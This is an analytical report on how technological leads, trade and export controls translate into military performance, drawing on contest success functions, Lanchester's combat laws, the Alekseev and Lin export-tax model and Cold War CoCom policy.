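# How a technological lead becomes military performance: models and evidence

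## The two links between a technological lead and military performance

A technological lead is the distance by which one country or army is ahead of another in some technology. It is usually measured in time, so a follower two years behind will be able to do in two years what the leader can do today. Military performance is what a force achieves in combat, such as the losses it inflicts relative to those it suffers, as distinct from the equipment it owns. Governments have long expected a technological lead to bring military performance. That expectation shapes research budgets, export rules, and how alarmed defence ministries are by a rival's inventions. Writers on AI races often assume that the country ahead in AI will be stronger in war. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme case, a "decisive strategic advantage", by which he meant an edge sufficient for complete world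 domination.

A technological lead could improve military performance in two ways. The first is the resource link, in which a new technology makes the whole economy more productive and frees labour, capital or income that the state may then use for arms. The second is the performance link, in which the technology goes into the weapons, sensors and planning tools themselves, so that the side with better technology can perform better in battle. In both cases, the state still has to turn the resources or equipment into forces in the field, and those forces have to fight.

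*Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a 2000 handbook from the American research institute RAND, describes a similar chain. It runs from national resources, with technology first on the list, through national performance to military capability. The handbook divides military capability into strategic resources (budgets, manpower, the defence industry), conversion capability (doctrine, training, organisation, the capacity to innovate) and combat proficiency. Economists use a simpler version. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) treats military capacity as the output of an ordinary production process that uses labour, capital and land. In a second step, which ordinary production lacks, the capacities of two rivals together determine each side's probability of winning.

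### A lead in time and a gap in performance

A technological lead is an amount of time, measured in months. A performance gap is the difference between what two sides' systems can do at a given moment, on a scale such as range, accuracy or speed. The size of the gap that a given lead produces depends on the pace of progress. Policy writing often treats the lead and the gap as the same quantity.

The military advantage from a six-month technological lead cannot be determined without knowing how fast the technology is improving. If performance rises by one unit a month, a leader at 12 has systems twice as good as those of a follower at 6. Four years later the two stand at 60 and 54, and the same lead gives an advantage of 11%. If progress stops, the follower catches up within six months. If performance doubles every four months, the leader's systems are always 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as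 good as the follower's. If it doubles every two years, they are always about 1.19 times as good.

### What an economy can put into arms

The effect of the resource link depends on how much of the economic gain goes to arms. Suppose an economy produces 100 and spends 3 of it on arms, and a new technology adds 10 to output. If households consume the whole gain, arms spending stays at 3. If the state keeps the arms share at 3%, arms spending rises to 3.3. If the whole gain goes to arms, arms spending rises to 13, more than four times the old level.

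The technology is the same in all these cases, so the spread in arms spending from 3 to 13 comes entirely from politics. A constant share is the natural guess when no threat pushes a government to change its habits. Even in the extreme case, where arms spending reaches 13, consumption stays at 97, so the population is no poorer than before. Without the technology, the same arms spending would have cut consumption to 87. A productive technology therefore makes a large build-up cheaper, but it adds very little to arms spending unless the government wants a build-up.

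### From arms to the chance of winning

How much security does a bigger arsenal buy? Economists answer with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' military strengths into a probability of winning. The form they use most goes back to Gordon Tullock's work of 1980 on lobbying:

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here A is one side's strength, B is the other's, and p is the probability that the first side wins. The exponent m sets how decisive an advantage in strength is. Jia and Skaperdas explain that the formula can arise when each side's performance is its military capacity multiplied by a random shock, and the side with the higher performance wins. If the shocks follow one particular distribution, the winning probabilities take this form, and a higher m means less noise. The outcome becomes random regardless of strength as m approaches zero, and the stronger side's probability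 of winning approaches one as m grows without limit.

Set the three cases from the previous section against a rival that still spends 3, and treat spending as strength:

| Use of the gain | Arms spending | p if m = 0.5 | p if m = 1 | p if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All consumed | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Constant share | 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| All to arms | 13 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

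A 10% advantage in arms raises the probability of winning only slightly above one half. The exponent would have to reach about 20 for the same advantage to give a probability of 0.87. The rival can also restore parity by raising its arms spending from 3% to 3.3% of an unchanged economy, whereas matching 13 units of arms would take 13% of its output.

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, gave a reason to expect such answers. He argued that poorer contenders have a rational motive to put relatively more into conflict than richer ones do. In his analysis, the richer side gains relative income only when conflict is decisive enough. When m is low, a richer economy may lose much of its advantage to its opponent's extra effort.

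*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) offers an alternative to the ratio form, in which the probability of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths through a logistic curve: p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(B − A))), where k plays a part like that of m. With k = 0.02, a force of 110 beats a force of 100 with probability 0.55, and a force of 1,100 beats a force of 1,000 with probability 0.88, although the advantage is 10% both times. The ratio form with m = 1 gives 0.52 for both. A side that commits nothing loses everything under the ratio form, but under the difference form it keeps some chance or share, 0.12 against an opponent of 100 in this example. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited near-ideal conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that stay fully effective, and that the difference form fit better where there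 are refuges, poor information and exhausted victors.

Nobody can say with much confidence which exponent is right for real wars. Jia and Skaperdas call the theory mature and the empirical work scarce, partly because good data on battles are hard to get. The table is best used to check what value of m a claim implies. For example, if a modest economic advantage settles a conflict, m must be very large.

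### Numbers against quality

Spending buys units, and technology improves them. Whether the number or the quality of units matters more depends on how the fighting goes, which contest success functions don't model. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester studied this question during the First World War, and the mathematician Niall MacKay explains the result using only school calculus.

In MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, R red units fight G green units with aimed fire. Each red unit destroys r green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys g red ones, so that

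dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant during the battle. If it is positive, only green can reach zero, and red wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality per unit times the square of its numbers, which is Lanchester's square law. A side with half as many units as its opponent needs four times the quality to match it. The equations in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) show that at exactly four times the quality, both forces shrink toward zero together and neither wins.

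In MacKay's counterintuitive example, red has twice as many units as green, but green's units are three times as good. Red wins with half its force left.

The linear law covers unaimed fire. Artillery that shells an area at random hits more when more enemies stand in it, so a side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the enemy's. Fighting strength is then quality times numbers, rather than quality times numbers squared. Lanchester reached the same result for ancient hand-to-hand combat. Under the linear law, a side with half the numbers needs only twice the quality to match its enemy, and green would win MacKay's battle.

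Under the linear law, having 10% more units adds as much strength as making each unit 10% more effective. Under the square law, it adds as much as making each unit 21% more effective, so increasing the number of units does more than improving each unit by the same percentage. Hirshleifer connected Lanchester's equations with his own work by noting that they leave no room for luck. The side that is stronger after adjusting for effectiveness is certain to win, which is the ratio form with m at infinity.

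MacKay adds a case that favours the technologically superior side. When a few excellent units face a much larger force, they find targets everywhere, while the larger force cannot use all its units against them at once. Early in the fight, losses follow something closer to the linear law, even with aimed fire. As the larger force shrinks, the ordinary equations apply again, and the technologically superior side may still lose.

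The laws describe real battles poorly. Researchers have fitted them to Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk, and MacKay judges the fits only partly successful. He suspects that nobody keeps good daily records under the conditions the equations require, which are constant slaughter without tactics. When analysts let the exponents vary, the best-fitting values differed so much from battle to battle that he thinks the approach is of little use for predicting any particular one. A broader analysis that he reports, by D. S. Hartley, implies that a side with half the numbers needs only about 1.6 times the quality, less than even the linear law requires. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), which adds the war in Ukraine to the list of applications, also calls the match with documented outcomes unsatisfactory and attributes the divergence to chance. The laws are still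 useful for asking under what conditions of fighting a given advantage in quality would be enough.

### What a technological gap does in combat

The six-month lead from above, with performance doubling every four months, gives a 2.8-fold performance gap. If that gap carried over one for one into quality per unit, the leading side would win with half its opponent's numbers under the linear law, where it would need a 2-fold quality advantage to draw level. It would lose under the square law, where drawing level would take a 4-fold advantage, or an eight-month lead.

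That "if" carries a great deal. Engineers measure performance on technical scales, and combat rarely responds to them in proportion. A simple way to picture this is a saturating curve,

effect = x / (x + K),

where x is technical performance and K is the level at which the effect reaches half its maximum. Let x describe an air-defence system and let the effect be the share of incoming missiles that it stops. The curve is an illustration, and no general law of combat stands behind it.

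How much a given lead improves performance depends on where the two sides stand when they meet. If the lead multiplies x by 2.8, a system that is already very good, with x at ten times K, goes from stopping 91% of the missiles to stopping 97%. A poor system, with x at a tenth of K, goes from 9% to 22%. The absolute gain is largest, at about 25 points, for a system that begins with x at about 0.6 of K and goes from 37% to 63%.

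A city under attack cares about the missiles that get through, however, and by that measure the good system improves proportionally more. The share that gets through falls from 9.1% to 3.4%, a cut of nearly two-thirds, while for the poor system it falls only from 91% to 78%. A technology can therefore look saturated by one measure while still improving quickly by another, so anyone arguing that extra performance no longer matters has to specify the outcome they are measuring.

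### Winning a war and fighting well

Testing any of this requires a measure of combat performance. Analysts often use the loss-exchange ratio, which is the casualties a side suffers divided by the casualties it inflicts, so a lower ratio is better. A side with a ratio of 0.5 suffers one casualty for every two it inflicts.

The exchange ratio is a poor guide to who wins the war. The Soviet Union won the Winter War of 1939–40 and took territory from Finland, despite suffering several casualties for each Finnish one. The United States inflicted far heavier losses than it suffered in Vietnam but did not get the outcome it fought for. How a war ends depends on stakes, endurance, allies and domestic politics, so a study that codes only victory and defeat can miss large differences in how well armies fought.

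Nor does the ratio isolate technology. MacKay's two armies show why, since his equations also yield the casualties. In every row below, red has twice the numbers and green three times the quality:

| Conditions of the fight | Winner | Winner's survivors | Green's loss-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire, all units at once | Red | 50% | 1.0 |
| Aimed fire, green meets red's two halves in turn | Green | 58% | 0.21 |
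| Unaimed fire | Green | 33% | 0.33 |

The ratio directly reflects the quality gap only in the last row, where it is one to three. In the first row, green gets only an even exchange despite its better equipment, because red's numbers offset that advantage. The second row's result comes from tactics alone, with green splitting the enemy and fighting each half with its whole force.

### Assumptions along the chain

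A claim that runs from a lead to performance leans on several assumptions at once, and most such claims leave them unstated.

Conversion is the assumption that freed resources become arms and that those arms become usable forces. The step from 3 to 3.3 or 13 is the political half of conversion, and the other half is practical. Jia and Skaperdas point out that modern warfare needs specialists with no civilian counterpart, so a productivity gain in offices and factories does not by itself free up any trained combat pilots.

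Armed forces also have to adopt new technology, and the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its effective military use, can be longer than the lead. If the leader is six months ahead but takes 24 months to get an invention into effective use, while the follower takes 12, the follower fields technology that is six months more advanced. With performance doubling every four months, the follower's fielded technology performs 2.8 times as well as the leader's, the same margin by which the leader is ahead in invention.

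Skill is easy to leave out because models usually hold it equal. Stephen Biddle, whose book *Military Power* came out in 2004, sorted explanations of victory into numbers, technology and force employment, meaning the tactics, doctrine and skill with which a force uses its equipment. *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (Dupuy Institute, 2016) reports his complaint that combat modellers treat force employment as a constant, or omit it, because they think nobody can measure it. He also argued that neither Lanchester's theory nor the rule of thumb that an attacker needs three to one had empirical support, and that predictions from force employment had a poor record too. His own theory nonetheless gives force employment as large a role as numbers and technology, according to the review *Military Power* (2005). The gap between green's ratios of 1.0 and 0.21 illustrates his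 point on a small scale.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from the leader to others, determines whether any lead is left by the time the fighting starts. A technology that everyone has can still change how wars are fought, but it gives the inventor's country no edge over an equally equipped opponent. The Dupuy Institute gives the example of machine guns, which shifted the advantage to defenders in the late nineteenth century, and tanks, which shifted it back to attackers.

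Finally, the opponent can look for countermeasures. In the saturating curve only the ratio of x to K matters, so an enemy who finds decoys or jammers that multiply K by 2.8 cancels the six-month lead without inventing anything comparable. Dispersal can do the same in MacKay's version of unaimed fire, where a force's strength falls in proportion to the area over which its enemy disperses. An enemy who spreads out over 2.8 times the ground cancels a 2.8-fold improvement in the guns, but scattered units have to regroup fast once the other side becomes able to aim.

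## Trade with a rival and the resources it frees for arms

Trade raises an economy's output much as a new technology does. A country that exports what it makes cheaply and imports what others make cheaply gets more from the same workers and machines. In 1993 the political scientists Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued that trade frees resources in both countries, and that each government can put some of them into its armed forces. A state that trades with a rival is therefore helping to pay for forces it may later have to fight. Gowa developed the argument in a book the following year.

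An externality is a cost or benefit that a deal brings to people who had no part in it. The harm that a state suffers when its trade strengthens a rival is a security externality. Firms trading wheat have no reason to take this harm into account, so their government has a reason to restrict trade with rivals. Trade with an ally brings a security benefit instead, because the state gains from the ally's extra strength. The argument applies to any goods, since trade in wheat or shoes frees resources for arms just as trade in steel does. This resource link requires neither trade in weapons nor a technological gap.

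### How the rival spends its gain

The externality does harm only if the rival spends part of its gain on arms and the result shifts the balance between the two forces, and trade guarantees neither. Actual budgets show how much these conditions matter. Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates, quoted in *Arming in the Global Economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2019), put American military spending in 2017 at $610 billion, or 3.1% of GDP, and Chinese spending at $228 billion, or 1.9%. Suppose that trade between the two countries adds $120 billion a year to each economy, which is about 1% of China's GDP.

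| Use of the gain | US military spending ($bn) | Chinese military spending ($bn) | US spending relative to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 610 | 228 | 2.7 |
| Both keep their arms share constant | 614 | 230 | 2.7 |
| China puts its whole gain into arms, the US keeps its share constant | 614 | 348 | 1.8 |
| Both put the whole gain into arms | 730 | 348 | 2.1 |

If both governments spend by habit, trade does not change the military balance. The last row shows that equal gains favour the smaller force when both countries spend all of them on arms. The American advantage shrinks because each country gains $120 billion, which is a fifth of the American military budget and more than half of the Chinese one.

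The gain in the third row would raise China's arms share to only 2.9% of GDP, still below the American share. As with a new technology, the gain only spares households a cut in consumption that a determined government could impose anyway. The argument is therefore strongest against a rival that wants to arm and cannot cut household consumption any further.

The freed resources also have to reach the battlefield in time. States sometimes keep trading with an enemy during a war. According to *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, they can judge this safe when they expect the war to end before the enemy can turn the gains into military capability. Britain expected the First World War to be short and at first let its firms export cotton, jute and steel to Germany, but the war lasted more than four years. In a long peacetime rivalry, this reason for trading mostly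 disappears because almost any gain has time to become arms.

### When two rivals trade with each other

Gowa and Mansfield take a government's wish to arm as given and examine what trade allows it to buy. Garfinkel and her co-authors built a model in which trade changes how much a government wants to arm.

In their model, two countries dispute a productive resource such as oil, land or water. Their example is the dispute over the Spratly and Paracel islands in the South China Sea. Each country also has its own uncontested labour and capital. The two governments first decide, at the same time, how much of that labour and capital to use for making guns. A contest success function then divides the disputed resource between them according to how many guns each has. Each country uses its share, along with its remaining labour and capital, to produce consumption goods. There are two such goods,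 and each country is relatively better at making one of them.

Without trade, a government weighs what extra guns would capture against the output it gives up to make them, and ignores its rival's losses. With trade, some of those losses hurt its own country too. The rival makes a good that the country's households import, and a rival with less oil or land makes less of it, so the price rises. Every extra gun therefore worsens the country's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to that of its imports.

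The size of the effect follows from a short formula. If s is the share of income that a country spends on the imported good, and σ (the elasticity of substitution) measures how easily buyers switch between the two goods, then

change in welfare = own output change − (s/σ) × (own output change − rival's output change),

with all changes in per cent. Take two countries of equal size, each spending half its income on imports, and suppose that some extra guns would capture resources worth 3% of output at a cost of 2%. The country's own output rises by 1% and its rival's falls by 3%. The first two rows of the table follow from the formula:

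| Trade regime | Welfare gain from the extra guns if σ = 2 | Welfare gain if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Trade with the rival | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Trade with a third country only | 1.25% | 1.1% |

When the goods are hard to replace (σ = 2), trade removes the reason to make guns that would otherwise be worth making. When buyers can switch more easily, trade restrains arming less, and if the two goods were perfect substitutes, it would have no effect. If the countries are equal and σ is 1 or below, neither arms.

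The third row describes two rivals who don't trade with each other and sell the same good to a friendly third country. Garfinkel and colleagues give India and Pakistan as an example of rivals with similar economies. Here, arming that cuts the rival's production also reduces competition in the export market, which raises the price of the country's own exports. Opening trade then makes both rivals arm more heavily than they would in isolation. If the gains from trade are small enough, the extra arming outweighs them and leaves both countries worse off than without trade.

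The peaceful result for trade between rivals has an exception when one country has far more capital per worker than the other. A move to trade can then lead that country to arm more while its opponent arms less, and the opponent may end up worse off. In simulations, this happened only with extremely uneven endowments, and the total amount of arms still fell. Tariffs and transport costs don't reverse this fall, as long as some trade takes place.

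This doesn't refute Gowa and Mansfield, whose mechanism is the effect of trade on income. Garfinkel and her co-authors left that effect out to study the effect on prices alone. Their earlier model, from 2018, included the income effect, which works in the opposite direction to the price effect. In that model, trade raised both countries' incomes and arms production, and the smaller country gained some power relative to the larger one, as in the last row of the budget table. The price effect also depends on governments noticing that their own arms programmes make imports more expensive, and holding back because of it. That is plausible for two large economies that depend heavily on each other, but hard to believe for small ones, whose output barely moves world prices.

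To find which effect is larger, Garfinkel and colleagues compared the military spending of 64 countries between 1986 and 1997 with their exports to rivals and to friends. They identified rivals using Thompson (2001), which lists pairs of countries whose diplomatic tensions carried a threat of war. Countries that exported more to rivals spent less on their armed forces, while among countries with rivals, those that exported more to friends spent more. Both patterns held after the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

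The choice of period also weakens the evidence. At the end of the Cold War, former enemies became less afraid of one another, which could have raised trade between them and cut their arms budgets without either causing the other. To deal with this, the paper predicts each country's trade from its past trade and the sizes of the trading populations, and uses these predictions in place of the actual figures. A test of the predictors' strength gave a value of 8, a little below economists' usual threshold of 10. Countries with no rivals also spent more on their forces when they exported more, even after the paper controlled for GDP, a result its theory does not cover. The version published in a journal in 2020, *Arming in the global economy*, measures trade costs instead of trade volumes and calls the evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

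### Do allies trade more?

If governments worry about strengthening rivals and welcome stronger allies, as Gowa and Mansfield argue, allies should trade more with each other than other pairs of countries do. Gowa and Mansfield tested this with data from 1905 onwards and found that alliances had a large effect on trade, and a larger one when the world was divided into two blocs than when there were several great powers. Later researchers did not consistently find the same thing.

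*Defense Pacts and International Trade* (Long 2003) offers a reason for the disagreement. Earlier studies had grouped all alliances together, but many alliances promise only neutrality, non-aggression or consultation. A state benefits from an ally growing richer and better armed only if that ally has promised to fight for it. Long therefore separated defence pacts from other alliances and examined trade between the major powers from 1885 to 1990, using two sources of alliance data. Members of defence pacts traded more with each other, while trade between members of other kinds of alliance was statistically indistinguishable from trade between countries with no alliance.

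That result is more specific than "allies trade more", so an alternative explanation would have to account for why the promise to fight matters. One possibility is that states sign defence pacts with partners they already depend on. Even if governments do steer trade by its effect on security, that shows only that they believe trade frees resources for arms, and they could be wrong.

A narrower test looks at dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses, such as semiconductors, machine tools and small drones. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) compares trade in these goods with trade in other goods, inside and outside the Cold War blocs. In 1990, membership of the same bloc favoured dual-use trade as much as a 40% subsidy would have done. By 2019 this advantage had vanished. Among today's blocs, the war in Ukraine has undone about half of the decline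 since 1995. A general preference for trading with friendly countries cannot explain the advantage, because it would also favour trade in other goods between the same countries. Security is the natural explanation, though some of the effect may come from the export rules of the time, which governments also wrote with security in mind.

### A defence department that goes shopping

Trade makes a rival richer, and trade in dual-use goods can also make its weapons cheaper. Alekseev and Lin, economists at Harvard Business School, built a model to work out how much a government should tax exports of these goods.

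The model extends a standard trade model in which households buy a mix of domestic and foreign goods. It adds a second final buyer, a defence department that buys physical goods with tax revenue. The government sets the defence budget so that one more dollar is worth as much spent on the armed forces as it is to households.

In most trade models, national welfare depends on what households consume. Alekseev and Lin add a term for a military contest with a rival, which rises with the home country's stock of military goods and falls with the rival's. An export that makes the rival's arms cheaper therefore lowers welfare at home, even if households consume no less. The buyer and the seller ignore this security externality, so the best export tax includes a part equal to the harm, as a tax on pollution does.

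The harm from selling to a rival is harder to work out for chips than for tanks, because an army buys few loose chips. It buys radios and missiles that contain them, and civilian factories buy most of the rest. Alekseev and Lin therefore trace each good through the network of industries that use it. Military centrality is the share of a good's sales that ultimately reaches the foreign military. Distortion centrality is the share that returns to the exporting country inside imported products, where an export tax would hurt that country's own consumers.

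Their illustration follows one dollar of American chip exports to China. Roughly 20 cents of it end up with the Chinese military, and roughly 10 cents return to the United States in electronics. If terms of trade are left aside, the rule for the best tax rate t is

t / (1 + t) = (w × military centrality − distortion centrality) / σ,

where w is the weight that the government puts on winning the contest relative to consumption, and σ again measures how easily the buyer can find a substitute. Suppose that σ is 2. With w at 1, the chip dollar gives (0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.05, so the best tax is about 5%. If tension rises and w doubles, the best tax jumps to about 18%. If China could replace American chips easily, with σ at 10 and w back at 1, the tax would be only 1%, because it would no longer deny China much. And if w falls below 0.5, the chips that come home matter more than the chips that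 reach the Chinese army, and the security case for a tax is gone.

Governments rarely fine-tune export taxes in this way. They often choose between free export and a ban. Alekseev and Lin treat a ban on chips as a second-best choice that makes sense when the best tax would have been high enough.

The rule above assumes that each government takes the other's military budget as fixed. If trade policy is set before military budgets, the home country also has to account for the rival's reaction. If the rival would cut its military budget when its inputs become more expensive, the home country has an added reason to tax exports and subsidise its own arms industry. The case for the tax is weaker if the rival would spend more to make up for the higher prices.

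### Which goods matter to an army

To find out which goods the rule would single out, Alekseev and Lin divided each good's military centrality in the American economy by its elasticity of substitution. The resulting scores run from 0 to 1. Aluminium powders rank first at 0.66, followed by warships at 0.58 and tanks at 0.56. Goods with higher scores are more likely to appear on official lists of sensitive goods. The chance of being on the European Union's 2018 dual-use list rises from 5% at the bottom of the ranking to 50% at the top.

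The paper reports that the measure explains 85% of the variation in average listing rates along the ranking, while the plain share of a good's sales that goes to the military explains 35%. The fit is much looser for single goods. In the paper's regression on more than 5,000 products, the measure explains about 6% of the variation. The measure also gives little information about frontier chips. Semiconductors score below radio equipment, and the paper suggests that this is because armies can use civilian versions and stockpile them easily. It adds that AI chips may be a bottleneck for innovation but not for the physical production of weapons.

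Agreement with the lists gives some confidence that the measure matches the judgment of export-control officials about which goods to list. Showing whether those goods change the course of a battle would require evidence from battles.

### A conflict prize of 2.5 times GDP

Alekseev and Lin then fitted a larger version of the model to a possible conflict between the United States and China, with the rest of the world as a bystander. The model uses the ratio form of the contest success function from the previous section. Each side's strength is its stockpile of military goods plus its new purchases, and Alekseev and Lin estimate the exponent, γ, at about 0.5.

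The estimate of the exponent γ comes from military spending, not from the outcomes of wars. It is the value that best fits how the Western bloc's military spending responded to the Eastern bloc's between 1950 and 2021, assuming that Western governments spent the right amount throughout. When Eastern spending collapsed after the Cold War, American spending fell less than one for one, which points to an exponent below 1. Different versions of the estimate range from 0.40 to 0.52. With an exponent of 0.5, a force twice as large as its opponent's wins with a probability of only 0.59. The estimate may describe how governments budget, but it would be a coincidence if it also described how wars go.

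The next unknown is how much the United States would value winning, a "conflict prize" that is inferred from its military spending. In a simplified example with γ at 0.5 and two equally strong sides, adding 1% to one side's military goods raises its chance of winning by 0.125 percentage points. If a country's strength consists only of its annual military purchases, and these come to 3.3% of GDP, the extra 1% costs 0.033% of GDP. A government that finds this purchase just worth making must value victory at 0.033% / 0.00125, or about 26% of GDP.

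A stockpile changes the sum drastically. Once the United States already owns military goods worth several years of purchases, the same money adds a much smaller percentage to its strength. A government that still bothers to spend it must care far more about winning. Alekseev and Lin's estimates, all as a percentage of annual US GDP, show the effect:

| What counts as strength | US military goods | Prize for the US, wages and prices fixed | Prize for the US, wages and prices adjust | Prize for China, wages and prices adjust |
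|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget only | 3 | 27 | 36 | 23 |
| Budget and own stockpile | 16 | 132 | 179 | 113 |
| The same, plus allies' budgets and stockpiles | 23 | 183 | 249 | 139 |

The headline figure, a prize of 2.5 times annual US GDP, comes from the last row. A different assumption about stockpiles gives 0.36 times. The paper acknowledges this sensitivity and uses the upper end because security has worsened since 2018, the year of its data, and because nobody knows the size of secret military budgets. Its stockpile figures are based on the book value of assets in defence accounts, which is a poor guide to what a twenty-year-old ship would contribute to a war.

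All the results also depend on an assumption about how to compare the two countries' military spending. At market exchange rates, the United States outspent China by 2.7 to 1 in 2017. Alekseev and Lin instead convert spending with price indices for industrial goods, which puts China's annual military purchases slightly above the American ones. In the baseline with allies included, the contest starts almost even, with the United States at 51%. Using these indices is defensible because Chinese factories and soldiers cost less.

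### What trade policy can do to the balance

In the fitted model, the best American export taxes, applied by the United States alone, raise the ratio of American to Chinese military goods by 1.7%. China's best export taxes move the ratio 2.1% in China's favour and hurt American consumers more, because the United States buys more from China than it sells there. If America's allies join in, the Western effect becomes three times as large as China's. If traders can ship goods through third countries, the effects fall by more than half. American import tariffs have a larger effect than export taxes, and they work mainly by shrinking China's income, the reverse of the channel Gowa and Mansfield describe.

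The 1.7% military effect depends heavily on how China's government reacts. That figure is based on the assumption that China spends a fixed share of household budgets on its armed forces, so a poorer China automatically buys fewer arms. If the government can instead raise taxes as it likes, the effect drops to 0.3%, because the government protects its forces and households bear the loss. Chinese consumption then falls by 1.4% relative to American consumption.

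Subsidies that shift resources from American export industries to the defence sector raise the ratio by 11%, and Alekseev and Lin rate them about five times as powerful as trade policy. Trade policy is weaker because both countries make most of their military goods at home, so a foreign supplier controls only a small part of the cost.

Even these changes are small compared with the stockpiles. In the baseline, American export taxes raise the country's chance of winning by about 0.03 percentage points, and industrial policy raises it by about 0.2. Roughly four-fifths of the estimated US welfare gain from export taxes comes from higher household consumption, because the taxes raise the prices foreign buyers pay. The rest comes from the military gain. If a war had used up the stockpiles, new production would matter much more, and the effect of trade policy would double. This long-war scenario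 is the only one in which export taxes have a meaningful military effect in the model.

The model counts a military good as strength as soon as the defence department owns it. It has no battles and no measure of how well a force uses what it buys. It also leaves out innovation and the spread of knowledge, which Alekseev and Lin name as a subject for later work. Inputs count roughly by what they cost and by how hard they are to replace in ordinary trade, which can miss the military value of a technological lead. In their appendix, Alekseev and Lin describe the radar of the F-35, an American fighter that costs more than $100 million. The radar relies on neodymium magnets from Chengdu in China, similar to the $2 magnets that adjust the seats in Tesla cars. The magnets are a tiny share of the aircraft's cost, but the model doesn't measure how much less the aircraft would be worth in combat without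 a working radar.

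## The American technological lead over the Soviet Union

Alekseev and Lin's model values a weapon at roughly what it costs. American planners in the Cold War believed that better technology made their weapons worth much more than that, and they needed to be right because they had fewer weapons. According to the Department of Defense's statement to Congress for fiscal year 1986, NATO countries built 1,570 tanks and 900 artillery pieces in 1984, while the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its Eastern European satellites, built 3,750 tanks and 4,050 artillery pieces. If the armies had had weapons in those proportions, each NATO tank would have needed to be 5.7 times as good as its opponent to fight on even terms under Lanchester's square law. Under the linear law, which applies to artillery shelling an area, each NATO gun would have needed to be 4.5 times as good.

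*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) recounts how the United States first planned to counter Soviet troop numbers with its monopoly on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima. The Carter and Reagan administrations later turned to advanced conventional weapons, among them stealth aircraft, which radar has difficulty detecting. That lead lasted much longer. Brow, an American air force officer, looks for the reasons in political rivalry, industrial capacity, secrecy and how well a military fits a technology into its strategy. But he notes that the United States used stealth mainly against much weaker opponents, so nobody knows how long the lead would have lasted in a war with the Soviet Union.

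### Protecting the lead with export controls

The United States and its allies tried to slow the spread of their technology through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls. This informal body had no treaty, and its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. From the early 1950s they kept common lists of goods that none of them would freely sell to communist countries, one for munitions, one for nuclear energy and one for dual-use goods.

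By the 1970s some CoCom members saw less need for strict controls and more profit in sales. Technology reached communist countries through CoCom-approved exceptions, loose readings of the control lists and perhaps deliberate violations. Some member governments had legal authority to control products but not technical data. A Pentagon advisory panel thought this was a serious gap because it considered the data more important than the products. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments.

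Bucy's task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as transistors and chips. For each industry, a subcommittee ranked 17 ways technology could pass from one country to another, and the rankings agreed closely. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, along with joint ventures and licences that included extensive teaching. Trade exhibits and sales of products without maintenance data ranked lowest. The task force thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how to make it. A rival needed design and manufacturing know-how, which engineers learn slowly but can teach quickly. A government cannot take this knowledge back once a company has passed it on.

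The task force made an exception for "keystone" equipment, a machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. A country that has the rest of the line can start mass production once it gets this machine. The same reasoning now supports restrictions on selling chip-making machines to China.

Bucy's group wanted officials to drop controls on most products and concentrate on controlling know-how. The licensing office received more than 200 requests a day, only 20 to 25 of them for exports to communist countries, and seemed to give a routine sale as much attention as the sale of a factory. Most of the subcommittee's members were executives from high-technology companies, which would have benefited from freer product sales. But a later panel with access to classified intelligence also concluded that copying from samples was generally unproductive for many items, including dense computer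 chips.

### Why a lead in time decays

The task force called lead time "extremely perishable". A leader has to find every improvement itself, while a follower makes its own improvements and also picks up the leader's as they become widely known. The effect is easy to put into numbers. Suppose the leader adds g units of performance a year. The follower adds f units by its own efforts and also closes a share d of the remaining gap each year by copying. If g is larger than f, the gap settles at the point where copying makes up for the follower's weaker efforts:

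performance gap = (g − f) / d, and lead in years = (g − f) / (g × d).

With g at 10, f at 6 and d at 0.2, the gap is 20 units, or two years of the leader's progress. Export controls that halve d to 0.1 double the lead to four years. But if the follower responds by investing more at home and f rises to 8, the lead falls back to two years, and the controls have only made the follower's progress more expensive. This was one of their aims. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, described denying technology as a way to force the Soviet Union to spend its own resources on military research, including on dead ends that Western results would have helped it avoid.

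The task force accepted that the gap would narrow in technologies that improve in small steps, whatever governments did, and it would have approved exports of these that brought the buyer only a small immediate gain. It wanted to deny technology that would give the buyer a revolutionary jump. A breakthrough is easier to keep secret because few people understand it at first and the company that owns it knows its value.

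### Two measures of the lead

The Pentagon published comparisons of American and Soviet technology alongside its annual budget requests. In the statement for fiscal 1986, one table covered twenty basic technologies, such as computers, radar and propulsion, that the department expected to change military capability over the next 10 to 20 years. Another covered weapons already in service. For each entry, experts agreed on whether the United States was superior, the Soviet Union was superior, or the two were equal, without using a common scale of performance. Arrows marked significant changes in either direction.

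Comparisons with the Soviet Union consistently favored the United States more in basic technology than in weapons. The earlier figures come from William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who told Congress in *The FY 1981 Department of Defense Program for Research, Development and Acquisition* (Perry, 1980) that the country still led in most critical technologies but was losing its advantage in deployed equipment.

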